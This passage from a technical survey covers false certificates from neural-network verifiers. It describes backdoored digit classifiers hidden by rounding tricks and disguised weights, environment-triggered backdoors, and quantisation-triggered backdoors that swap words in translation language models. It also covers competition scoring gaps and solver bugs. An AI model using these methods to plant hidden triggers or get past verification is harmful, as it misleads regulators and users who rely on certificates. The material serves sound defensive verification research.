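An *adversarial instance* is a network, or a question about a network, that makes a verifier give the wrong answer, whereas an *adversarial example* is an input that makes the network itself give the wrong answer. Jia and Rinard's darkened images produced mild adversarial instances, since the network was ordinary and the verifier was wrong only about points right next to the decision boundary. Someone who also chooses the weights can make a verifier wrong about half of all possible inputs.

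Suppose a regulator requires a robustness certificate before a company may sell a classifier. The company wants a certificate for a network that misbehaves on inputs it chooses. It picks the architecture and weights, and the regulator runs the verifier. The company knows which verifier the regulator uses and can practise on its own copy. After certification, the company also controls the software that runs the network, including the order in which it adds numbers. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a company could get MIPVerify to certify the network.

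### A switch hidden by rounding

Their simplest network takes one number x between 0 and 1 and has four ReLU neurons that matter:

A = max(0, x − 0.5)
B = max(0, 1 − 3A)
C = max(0, ωB − ω + 1)
D = max(0, 1 − 2C)

The label is "first" if C is at least D, and "second" otherwise. The weight ω is very large, for example 10^17. When x is 0.5 or less, A is 0 and B is 1, so C = ω − ω + 1 = 1, D = 0 and the label is "first". When x is even slightly above 0.5, B falls below 1 and ωB − ω becomes a very large negative number, so C is 0, D is 1 and the label is "second".

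In double precision, ω + 1 − ω evaluates to 0, just as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 does in single precision. A program that adds in this order therefore computes C = 0 and the label "second" for every input. The company's own software adds the 1 last and gets the right result. The solver behind MIPVerify rearranges the arithmetic, by rules that are often a trade secret, and loses the 1 to rounding.

Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether every input from 0 to 1 has the same label as x = 0.75. They tried 500 values for the slope of B, each with 17 values of ω from 2^54 to 2^70, on three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). In every case the range contains an input with a different label, but none of the solvers found one.

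This is a failure of premise 3 because the fault is in the verifier's arithmetic. A verifier that computed with exact fractions would find the "first" region immediately. In Murray's altered networks, by contrast, the harmful rounding happens in the network as it runs.

A weight of 10^17 would stand out in a list of the weights, so the researchers replaced it with a chain of 20 or 50 layers whose weights multiply to ω. For ω = 2^54, the average weight is about 6.5 with 20 layers or 2.1 with 50, which looks unremarkable. The disguised network defeated all three solvers in 92% to 99% of trials at that value of ω, depending on the slope, and in every trial at larger values.

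### A backdoor in a digit classifier

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Zombori and colleagues built one into an MNIST classifier that other researchers had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The trigger is a brightness above 0.05 in the top-left pixel, which is always 0 in MNIST.

The altered network makes two copies of its ten class scores and shifts the second by one place, so the score for "3" sits where the score for "4" belongs. Neuron C controls which copy is used. When the trigger is present, C is 1 and the network subtracts 2,000 from every score in the original copy, so the ReLU step turns them all into zeros. When the trigger is absent, the network zeroes the shifted copy in the same way. The last layer adds the two copies, so only the nonzero copy affects the output, and a "3" with the trigger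 is classified as a "4".

Changing one pixel by slightly more than 0.05 triggers the backdoor in any test image, so no image is robust at a distance of 0.1. The true error rate under attack is 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

Two standard attack programs, which search for misclassified inputs but prove nothing, did much better than the complete verifier. One succeeded on more than 30% of the images and the other on more than 90%. A regulator who ran either of them would have caught this company. But when the researchers changed the trigger to a pattern of dark and bright pixels in a 3 × 3 corner, both attacks' success rates fell below 3%, the same as on the original network.

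They also made quick trials of four other verifiers, without tuning any of them:

| Verifier | Four-neuron switch | Backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | correct | could not process it |
| Neurify | wrong at distances above about 0.85 | "safe" for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | wrong after a small change to the switch | "safe" for 180 of 980 images, undecided on 800 |
| RefinePoly | not run | "safe" for 33 of 980 images, undecided on 947 |

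Every "safe" result in the table is a false certificate. Some of Neurify's may have another cause, since its bounds included infinities and undefined values. RefinePoly, the version of ERAN's DeepPoly method that also calls a solver, certified 928 images on the original classifier but only 33 on the altered one. A user with both networks would notice the drop, but the regulator has only the altered network. ReluVal, which works with intervals, passed the one test it could run. Zombori and colleagues doubted that it would withstand an attack designed for it, because it widens its intervals by a fixed constant regardless of the size of the numbers.

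### Perturbing the weights

The proposed defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before running the verifier. The switch works only because two copies of ω cancel exactly. After the perturbation they differ by millions, so the 1 that the solver previously rounded away no longer matters. If the difference is negative, C is 0 for every input and the backdoor never activates. If it is positive, C is huge whenever the trigger is present, and rounding cannot hide it. The two outcomes are about equally likely.

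Perturbation hardly changes a network without a backdoor. The original classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11% and its error rate under attack of 4.38%. In a perturbed copy of the backdoored network, the backdoor still worked, but MIPVerify now found a misclassified neighbour for 98.3% of the test images. A regulator can repeat the test with new perturbations, or certify the perturbed network and require the company to deploy it.

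Perturbing the weights by one part in a billion defends against one trick, and the researchers conjecture that there are others. It would do nothing against Murray's networks, because storing the weights in single precision would round away so small a change. Giving the verifier more precision than the network doesn't help either, since it allows attacks like Murray's. Other researchers have since built backdoors that activate only at a particular precision or on a particular type of hardware.

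### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zombori and colleagues targeted a weakness they already knew about. Unknown soundness bugs are harder to find because nobody knows the right answer on difficult instances. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every instance in a set of vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the architecture common in language models. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

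Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount that episode in *SoundnessBench* and offer test networks for which the answer is known. They choose a random input and a random label for it, then plant a counterexample near a corner of the box of allowed inputs. Training has two conflicting goals, which are to give the planted point the wrong label and to give the right label to every other point in the box that an attack can reach.

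For the planted point, the training penalty is

max(0, right score − wrong score + 0.01)

This drops to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so training does not reward a larger lead, which would make the point easier for attacks to find. For the rest of the box, the researchers ran an attack in each round of training and corrected the network on whatever it found. Each correction tended to undo earlier ones, so they retrained on the results of the last 300 rounds. In tests on one architecture, retraining on only the latest round left no counterexamples hidden, and removing the cap on the lead left at most 1.2 in 10 hidden on average.

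They then ran a much stronger attack, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every counterexample it found. That left 206 counterexamples across 26 small networks. In one network with an allowed distance of 0.5, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 from a correctly classified point. The set also has 260 ordinary instances, so a developer cannot assume that every instance is unsafe.

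Three established verifiers certified some of the unsafe instances:

- α,β-CROWN, the successor of β-CROWN, and a separate tool called NeuralSAT both went wrong on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces patches of an image with their averages. In one mode, each certified all ten of the unsafe instances on two of these networks.
- The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 of 30 unsafe instances on two vision transformers and a network with smooth (tanh) neurons.

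The first bug was in auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. Its code worked only when the patches neither overlapped nor left gaps, and otherwise gave wrong bounds without warning. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed the bug, since both had it and returned the same false verdicts. The library's developers have fixed it. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

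A fourth verifier, PyRAT, made no mistakes. That is weak evidence in its favour, because it could not process the transformers and proved nothing on the average-pooling networks, safe or unsafe.

The benchmark can also miss substantial faults. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking their bounds towards the value at the centre of the box. On the four networks they tried, the first false certificate appeared only when they had shrunk the bounds by 26% to 50%. A verifier whose bounds are 20% too narrow would therefore have passed on all four. They present these results as a sign that the benchmark works, and it does for large faults.

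### Wrong verdicts in the annual competition

VNN-COMP is the main public test of these tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools and 3,373 instances in the main track. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

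The organisers usually don't know the right answer. When tools disagree, the tool claiming a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. A tool therefore loses points for a wrong "true" only if a rival finds a valid counterexample. With these scores, a tool gains points on average by answering "true" without proof whenever the chance of a rival finding one is below 1 in 16.

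Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to check. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs violated the specification on one machine but not on another, so the organisers published two sets of results. Earlier editions had also accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed region, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the input constraints exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample got its points, but tools that had claimed a proof were not penalised, even if the proof was false.

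Eight of the 13 tools had at least one wrong result in the main track:

| Tool | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The count includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so these are not all soundness bugs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, which does not harm anyone relying on its proofs.

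VNN-COMP has included a version of SoundnessBench since 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every instance in that year's version had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid false certificates by never answering "true". The 2026 version mixes instances with and without counterexamples, and five tools each proved 14 of its 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for another 45, so the best tools can now find planted counterexamples. Its only wrong result was also on this benchmark, where NeuralSAT had eight.

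The vision transformer benchmark from 2023 is still in use, and the correct answers to its instances are still unknown. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. Marabou's unsound proofs in 2023 scored just as well. ACT may have found a better method for transformers, but it came tenth overall and gave wrong results on two other benchmarks. On a set of ordinary image classifiers, it solved 24.5% of the instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 80%.

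SobolBox samples inputs, follows the most promising ones towards the extremes of the network's output, and answers "true" if the extremes it finds satisfy the property. Its developer openly calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition accepted 204 of them as correct.

### What a clean record supports

Many users would trust a verifier because it has been right on every benchmark so far. Vibecheck is the strongest example. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8, and it came second in the main track with 1,947 "true" verdicts and no wrong results. If those instances were a random sample of the ones a user will encounter, and if every error had been detected, the rate of false "true" verdicts would be below about 0.15% with 95% confidence.

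The transformers and SobolBox show that errors can go undetected. The other condition, that future instances resemble past ones, can fail even when nobody is trying to fool the verifier. auto_LiRPA gave correct bounds for average pooling as long as patches neither overlapped nor left gaps, so more tests on such layers would never have revealed the bug. NeuralSAT solved all 100 instances of a benchmark built from logic puzzles with known answers, but gave 86 wrong results on a set of sentence classifiers in the same competition.

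The condition certainly fails when someone designs the network to defeat the verifier. For example, MIPVerify's results on the original digit classifier did not predict what it would report on the backdoored one.

Keeping only the networks that pass verification can also produce false certificates, even if nobody designed a network to fool the verifier. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one unsafe network in 1,000. A developer trains 1,000 candidates, all of them unsafe, and keeps whatever passes. On average one will pass, and any certificate the developer gets will be false despite the verifier's low error rate.

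Training against the verifier makes the search more efficient. *Certified training* minimises a loss that includes bounds of the kind a verifier computes, and six image classifiers in the 2026 competition were made this way. If the code for those bounds has a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA, training can improve the computed bound by making the network safer or by exploiting the bug, and nothing in the procedure favours making the network safer. Neither Zombori and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested how often training exploits such bugs. A developer can reduce the risk by checking the finished network with a verifier that shares no code with the training software.

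A verifier's clean test record is reasonable evidence that its verdict on a network is correct if the network was trained without reference to the verifier, uses layer types the tests covered, and was checked with the same version of the tool. Otherwise, the individual verdict needs its own support. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring tools to supply a proof for each "true", as they already supply a counterexample for each "false".

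## When the verified network is not the one that runs

A "true" result, even one with a checkable proof, applies only to the network that the verifier read. Before that network reaches a product, engineers may store its weights in fewer bits, convert the file, compile it for a particular chip and add code that resizes the images. Each of these steps can make premise 4 false.

### Deployed soundness

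Szász and colleagues write f for the network on paper and r for the network that runs. r depends on an environment E, which includes the number format and the order of operations. Part of E can be random, for example if the order of additions changes between runs, so r(x; E) is the set of all possible outputs for the input x.

Suppose the outputs are the leads of the winning class over its rivals, so that the label stays the same as long as no lead is negative. For an input x*, the two robustness claims are:

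On paper: f(x) ≥ 0 for every x within ε of x*

Deployed: z ≥ 0 for every representable x within ε of x* and every z in r(x; E)

A verifier has deployed soundness in E if the deployed claim is true whenever the verifier returns "true". Neither claim implies the other. The deployed claim covers fewer inputs, because a program only receives numbers its format can represent, but it may cover many outputs for each input. It also has no definite meaning until E is specified, and most certificates don't specify it.

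### One sum in two orders

As the Continental slides pointed out, interval arithmetic can miss a value that a program computes in a different order. Whether it does depends on the order that the verifier uses. Take this sum in single precision:

1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24

Adding from left to right is exact at every step and gives 2, so interval arithmetic in the same order returns the interval [2, 2]. A program that starts with the large number instead computes 2^24 + 1 + 1 − 2^24. Rounding removes each 1, and the result is 0, which is outside the interval.

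If the verifier also uses the second order, the interval is [2^24, 2^24 + 2] after the first addition and [2^24, 2^24 + 4] after the next. After the subtraction it is [0, 4], which contains both results.

Szász and colleagues prove that an interval computed in a given order always contains both the exact sum and the sum the machine computes in that order, because at every addition the interval's lower end rounds down at least as far as the machine's result does. A verifier is therefore safe if it uses the machine's order. When that order is unknown, the verifier is still safe if it happens to use the order with the lowest possible result, since its lower bound then holds for all the others. But they also prove that if the environment allows every order, the interval misses a possible result for some sums and orders.

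Sorting the numbers before adding them does not reliably give the lowest sum. Starting with 2^24 and adding 1.25 three times gives 2^24 + 6, because each addition rounds up. Adding the three small numbers first gives 3.75, and the total rounds to 2^24 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest sum is NP-hard in general, which would rule out any fast method that always works. DeepPoly and CROWN handle expressions instead of plain intervals, but they have the same problem because they fall back to interval arithmetic when adding constants.

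A verifier can also avoid the search by bounding the error for all orders at once. Murray's rounding bound does this because it depends only on the number of products and their sizes. For the sum above, it allows an error of about 8, which covers the discrepancy of 2. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was sound in a random environment, and Murray's check comes close to providing one for ordinary ReLU networks. Murray leaves merged operations and hardware-specific routines to future work.

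### Networks that respond to their environment

A sum whose result depends on the order of addition can trigger a backdoor. Szász and colleagues added a neuron with constant inputs, whose output is just the sum of its weights, to the MNIST classifier that Zombori and colleagues had used. They connected it to the same mechanism for shifting the class scores by one place. The backdoor is now triggered by the environment rather than by a pixel, as it was in the earlier attack, so the same file classifies images accurately on one machine and gets nearly every image wrong on another.

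The result of the simplest switch, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, depends on the floating-point precision. The results of three others, Order1, Order2 and Order3, depend on the order of additions. In the table, W is a power of two so large that adding 1 to it has no effect. The researchers ran the order networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then tested all the networks with eight verifiers in ten settings, using 100 test images and a distance of 0.1.

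| Network | Sum in the switch | Environments where it misbehaved | Verifier settings that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | W + 1 − W | every one with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | four W/4, then 1, then four −W/4, all repeated 15 times | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 1/256, then W − W | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then W − W | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

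With PyTorch on a graphics card, Order1 labelled 0.11% of the test images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. The verifiers all caught it because it also misbehaves in exact arithmetic, where its sum is 15 and sets off the switch.

Order2 and Order3 behave well as mathematically defined, so they are the backdoors that test whether a verifier can detect a difference between the network it verifies and the one that runs. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three settings of β-CROWN missed both. The four methods in ERAN (DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) detected Order2, probably because they widen their intervals, but missed Order3. A verifier that missed a backdoor typically reported the same robust accuracy as for the original classifier. MIPVerify, for instance, certified 97 of the 100 images.

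The Order3 result is the most debatable, since the network never misbehaved in any environment the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should cover every order anyway, because nobody can easily list the orders a complex system might use. That demand is fair if the customer will choose the hardware, but stricter than necessary for a device whose software never changes. The precision result is harder to dismiss, since switching between single and double precision is routine and nothing in the verifiers' reports indicated that the verdict held for only one of them.

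The huge weights would be easy to spot. Szász and colleagues did not try to hide them, but they suggest doing so by spreading them over several layers, as Zombori and colleagues did.

### Answers that depend on other users

Variation in an ordinary environment can change a large language model's answer to the same prompt, even at "temperature 0", where the program always picks the most probable next token (a small unit of text). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers.

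Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model gives different results for the same input, the variation comes from the *batch size*, the number of requests that a server processes together. When there are many requests, each processor core can add up a whole sum by itself, but when there are few, the software may split a sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of additions. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the result looks random to any one user. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a different and common explanation, that parallel threads on a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this does not cause the variation in language models, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave identical bits every time.

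The number format makes this worse. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format whose significand has only 8 binary digits, so the gap just above 1 is about 0.0078. One of Yuan and colleagues' examples is the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, slightly more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding each small number in turn gives 1.

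One study tested four models in 12 configurations that differed in the type of graphics card, the number of cards and the batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, or almost three problems. In single precision, the standard deviation was zero. The two models that do not write out long chains of reasoning varied by less than two points in BF16. Reasoning models often have two nearly tied candidates for the next token. In one case, their probabilities were 46.65% and 46.64%. If a rounding difference changes which token the model picks, everything it writes afterwards can differ.

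These were tests, not proofs, but they have the same gap. A safety test of a language model on one server is evidence about how the model behaves in that server's configuration, but the product may run in a different one.

### Fixing the order of operations

If the order of addition never changes, r(x; E) shrinks to a single value, and interval arithmetic bounds it as long as the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that contain long sums so that the order is the same at every batch size. All 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt then matched, but 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

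vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, soon added deterministic modes. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether these modes return the same bits when the server groups requests differently, processes a long prompt in pieces, or reuses stored results from an earlier request. With the model Llama 3.1 8B most configurations passed. With Gemma 3 4B, all four deterministic configurations failed in every category, and both of vLLM's matched in none of the 90 comparisons that split the prompt into pieces. The developers had fixed the order for different batch sizes, but the order also depended on other things.

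Vosti is a replacement with a machine-checked proof. It may group requests and reuse stored results, but it must apply the same floating-point operations in the same order to each token. One part of the proof shows that the scheduling code always passes on the right data. The other shows that the GPU routines process equal data identically, regardless of what else is in the batch. Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but more slowly than the default modes of either program. It also reads prompts more slowly than both.

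Qin and colleagues' guarantee of determinism still depends on trusting the compiler, the graphics processor, the tool that analyses the routines and the link between the two halves of the proof. It does not extend across different number formats, compiler versions or chips. Determinism gives a verifier a fixed computation to check, but it does not imply that the answers are correct. An engine that always returned zeros would also satisfy their definition.

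Estimates of how much determinism slows a model down vary widely because they use different baselines. In *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needs determinism to a batch of ten ordinary ones cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, since all of them had to use the slower routines. *EigenAI* (2026) puts the extra delay at about 1.8% with carefully tuned routines on one generation of chips. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the standard fast routines and pads the work so that they always run at controlled sizes, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than making every routine independent of the batch size. Determinism now looks practical for anyone who controls the server, but it is hard to require of a company that rents whatever hardware is available.

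### Quantised networks

*Quantisation* stores a network's weights, and often the values passed between its layers, in fewer bits, for instance as 8-bit integers. This saves memory and power, so it is standard on phones and embedded devices. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes several interpretations of one set of weights, such as the exact, 32-bit floating-point and k-bit integer interpretations, each of which is a different function.

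The differences are much larger than ordinary rounding errors, and more bits do not always bring the verdict closer to the original. Suppose the two-neuron classifier subtracted 1.3 instead of 1, and take ε = 0.345. The lowest value of h₁ + h₂ in the square is then 1.31, so the lowest score is 0.01 and the claim is true. Now let the hardware store the constant 1.3 as a multiple of some fixed step, with everything else exact:

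| Step | Stored constant | Lowest score | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5 | −0.19 | false |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 0.06 | true |
| 1/16 | 1.3125 | −0.0025 | false |
| 1/64 | 1.296875 | 0.013125 | true |

The constant is sometimes above 1.3 and sometimes below, so the verdict switches back and forth. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that this happens in general. A network can be robust with some number of bits and not with more, or the reverse. Quantisation can also make a robust real-valued network non-robust, or a non-robust one robust. A certificate for the 8-bit version therefore doesn't establish whether the 6-bit or 10-bit version is robust.

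An attacker can exploit this because many different weights round to the same stored value. With a step of 0.1, for example, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. The attacker can therefore adjust a harmful network's full-precision weights within these ranges until the network behaves well, while its quantised version stays exactly as harmful as before. Egashira and colleagues first demonstrated such backdoors in language models. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) extended them to two models that translate English into Ukrainian. At 16-bit precision, neither model swapped the words for "friend" and "enemy" in any of the test sentences. The models swapped 56% and 83% of these words in an 8-bit format, and 82% and 85% in a 4-bit format called NF4.

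The test sentences were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn. The altered models also scored 5 to 6 points lower on a standard measure of translation quality even at full precision, so a strict buyer might have rejected them. But a buyer who checked the 16-bit model for swapped words would have found none.

Changing the format sometimes disables the backdoor. The versions of the two models that targeted the 8-bit format swapped 84% and 86% of the words in that format. In NF4, a 4-bit format, one still swapped 46% and the other about 5%. In two other 4-bit formats, both swapped about 5% or 6%. The effect is too erratic to serve as a defence, and Dardini and colleagues conclude that people must test the model in its final configuration.

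*ReQOR* (2026) proposes a way to repair a suspect quantised model when the full-precision version is also available. The method compares the two versions' internal values on harmless inputs and corrects the changes that quantisation introduced, using the full-precision version as the reference. It assumes that the full-precision version is benign, so it can restore agreement between the two but cannot show that either is safe.

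### Verifying the integers directly

The most direct repair is to verify the quantised network itself. Adding integers gives the same result in any order if nothing overflows, so Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as integers with a fixed scale, as a promising route to deployed soundness. The engineer still has to check for overflow, because many chips replace a sum that is too large with the largest number available, which makes the order matter again. In signed 8-bit arithmetic of this kind, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 127 − 100 = 27 from left to right, but 100 if the subtraction comes first.

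Many quantised language models still do some of their arithmetic in floating point. The 8-bit format that Dardini and colleagues used keeps unusually large values in 16-bit floating point, so the order in which those values are added can still affect the result.

Verifying the quantised network also takes more computation. Deciding robustness for a real-valued ReLU network is already NP-complete. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that the quantised problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. A verifier must reason about each rounding step, and rounding breaks the piecewise-linear structure that makes ReLU networks manageable. The report also describes techniques that outperform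 earlier tools by several orders of magnitude on robustness problems, which makes it feasible to verify small networks. For those, verifying the integer network is the better choice because it removes the gap between formats instead of estimating it.

### Conversion, compilation and preprocessing

A network usually passes through several file formats between training and use, and the verifier may read a different one from the product. Converting the weights to a smaller format rounds them, and values outside the new format's range can overflow. BF16 can represent numbers far above a million, but the largest finite number in FP16, the other common 16-bit format, is 65,504. The constants of 10^6 in Murray's altered networks would therefore become infinite in FP16. A converter also has to preserve conventions such as how a layer treats the edge of an image. A mistake there changes the function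 the network computes, even if every weight is preserved exactly.

A *deep-learning compiler* then translates the network into code for a particular chip. To make the code fast, it merges layers, reorders sums and chooses among specialised versions of each routine. These changes can alter the output even if the compiler is correct. For example, many chips can multiply and add in one step with a single rounding. In single precision, let a = 1 + 2^−12 and compute a · a − (1 + 2^−11). The result is 0 if the program rounds the product first, but the combined step gives the exact answer, 2^−24. The floating-point standard allows both results, yet rounding the product first can turn off a neuron that should be slightly positive.

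Qin and colleagues traced some of their mismatches to choices of this kind. In both vLLM and SGLang, one routine chose which specialised version to run based on the longest sequence in the batch. In a deterministic mode of vLLM, whether the software skipped or processed a block of irrelevant entries could change a stored value from minus infinity to zero, which affected later rounding. Qin and colleagues stress that such differences are not necessarily bugs.

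A bound over all orders of operations covers legitimate reordering, but not a compiler fault such as a dropped term, which can produce a result that no order of correct operations would give. Comparing the compiled network with a reference on test inputs catches large faults. The comparison has to use the final hardware and batch size, because Order2 misbehaved in only one of eight environments. Other tools check compiled routines by proof. Qin and colleagues mention Volta, which compares optimised graphics-processor code with a reference implementation but treats the numbers as exact reals. It can therefore detect a missing term but not a rounding difference, so it complements a rounding bound.

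A camera image may also be cropped, resized and rescaled before it reaches the network, and robustness claims usually cover only changes made after these steps. Resizing can enlarge a disturbance. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of nearby pixels, with some negative weights. Halfway between two pixels, the weights along one direction are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. They add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 1.25, and to about 1.56 over both directions. Changing every camera pixel by up to 0.1 can therefore change a resized pixel by up to about 0.156, so a certificate for a distance of 0.1 at the network's input does not cover a distance of 0.1 at the camera.

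Units cause a similar problem. If the software divides pixel values by 0.3 before the network sees them, a certified distance of 0.1 after the division is only 0.03 in the original image. Cropping, resizing and dividing by a constant are linear operations, so an engineer can add them to the network as an extra layer and verify the combined network. This takes little work, and there is rarely a good reason to leave them out. Decoding a compressed photograph is harder to include.

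### Checking the deployed file

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Publishing the hash of the verified file and comparing it with the hash of the file on the device takes seconds and catches substitutions, accidental updates and unrecorded conversions. The engineer should take the hash after the last conversion, because in the translation attack a hash of the 16-bit file would have matched, and the harmful model would have appeared later on the user's machine.

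A matching hash doesn't identify the environment in which a network runs. Order1, for example, was the same file at batch sizes of one and ten. A certificate's record therefore also needs the number format, software versions, chip type and batch size, and the device should refuse to run the network in any other configuration. Vosti similarly rejects settings outside its verified set instead of choosing new ones while running.

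### When the deviations really are tiny

Many engineers would say that these differences are harmless in networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray's search of natural networks mostly supports this view for image classifiers in single precision. These classifiers also run only once per image, so a small error cannot build up over repeated runs.

Rounding in BF16 is 65,536 times as coarse as in single precision, and a 4-bit format allows only 16 possible values for each stored weight. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so one changed token can affect thousands of later ones. If an input is near the decision boundary, a small numerical change can alter its classification. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

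How much a deviation matters also depends on the property being verified. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This difference would violate a property that specifies the exact wording, but not one that only requires the right city.

An engineer who trained the network, runs it in single precision and needs only a label with a comfortable margin can reasonably accept the difference between the verified network and the one that runs. Anyone who quantises the network after verifying it should verify or test it again, even if they trained it themselves.

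## Wrong answers from SAT, SMT and integer-programming solvers

Many verifiers translate the question into a standard mathematical form and use a general-purpose solver to search for violations, as MIPVerify does with Gurobi. The solver then becomes part of the trusted computing base, and it can be a very large part. Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft, had more than 436,000 lines of code in 2020.

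### What the solvers decide

A *SAT solver* takes a formula whose variables are either true or false and looks for values that make the formula true. If such values exist, the formula is *satisfiable* and the solver returns them. Otherwise the formula is *unsatisfiable*. An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) does the same for formulas that also involve numbers, text strings, arrays or other data. Each kind of data has its own *theory*, a set of rules for reasoning about it. A *mixed-integer programming solver*, such as Gurobi, returns the best solution to a mixed-integer linear program or reports that there is none.

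To prove a property, the verifier uses the solver to search for a violation. For the two-neuron classifier with ε = 0.3, a violation is an x₁ between 0.7 and 1.3 and an x₂ between −0.3 and 0.3 that give a negative score. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists, so the verifier returns "true". With ε = 0.6 there are violations, and the solver might return (0.4, 0).

A solver can wrongly return "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". A false "satisfiable" is easy to detect because it comes with an input to try. If the solver returned (0.7, 0) at ε = 0.3, running the network on that input would give a score of 0.4 and reveal the error. A false "unsatisfiable" comes with no input, so if the solver returned one at ε = 0.6, the verifier would report a proof. For this reason, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational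 Fuzzing*, use "critical" only for a false "unsatisfiable".

Most researchers who test SMT solvers call both a false "satisfiable" and a false "unsatisfiable" soundness bugs. Only a false "unsatisfiable" makes a verifier of this kind accept a false claim, so their counts are an upper limit on the number of bugs that could produce false proofs.

### Testing with formulas whose answer is known

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. In 2009, Brummayer and Biere built FuzzSMT, which generated random formulas about arrays and bit-vectors (fixed-length binary numbers). It found several bugs in early versions of Z3 and in CVC3, another SMT solver. But nobody knows the right answer to a random formula, so FuzzSMT could detect a wrong answer only when two solvers disagreed.

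Mansur and colleagues avoided this problem with STORM, a tool that generates only satisfiable formulas. STORM takes an existing formula, gives its variables random values and works out which parts are true. It combines the parts into new conditions using "and" and "not", and negates any condition that comes out false. The chosen values satisfy all the conditions, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is always wrong.

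One formula that exposed a bug in Z3 boils down to three conditions:

not B
not (not A and B)
A

The conditions hold when A is true and B is false, but one of Z3's optional simplification procedures led it to return "unsatisfiable". Z3 returned the correct answer for the equivalent condition "not B and A".

STORM found 29 previously unknown bugs of this kind in three of the seven solvers tested, with 23 in Z3 and its variants, 4 in Yices2 and 2 in MathSAT5. The formulas it started from, which included the benchmarks of the annual SMT competition, had not triggered any of them. However, STORM rediscovered only 6 of the 21 critical bugs that other people had reported over three months.

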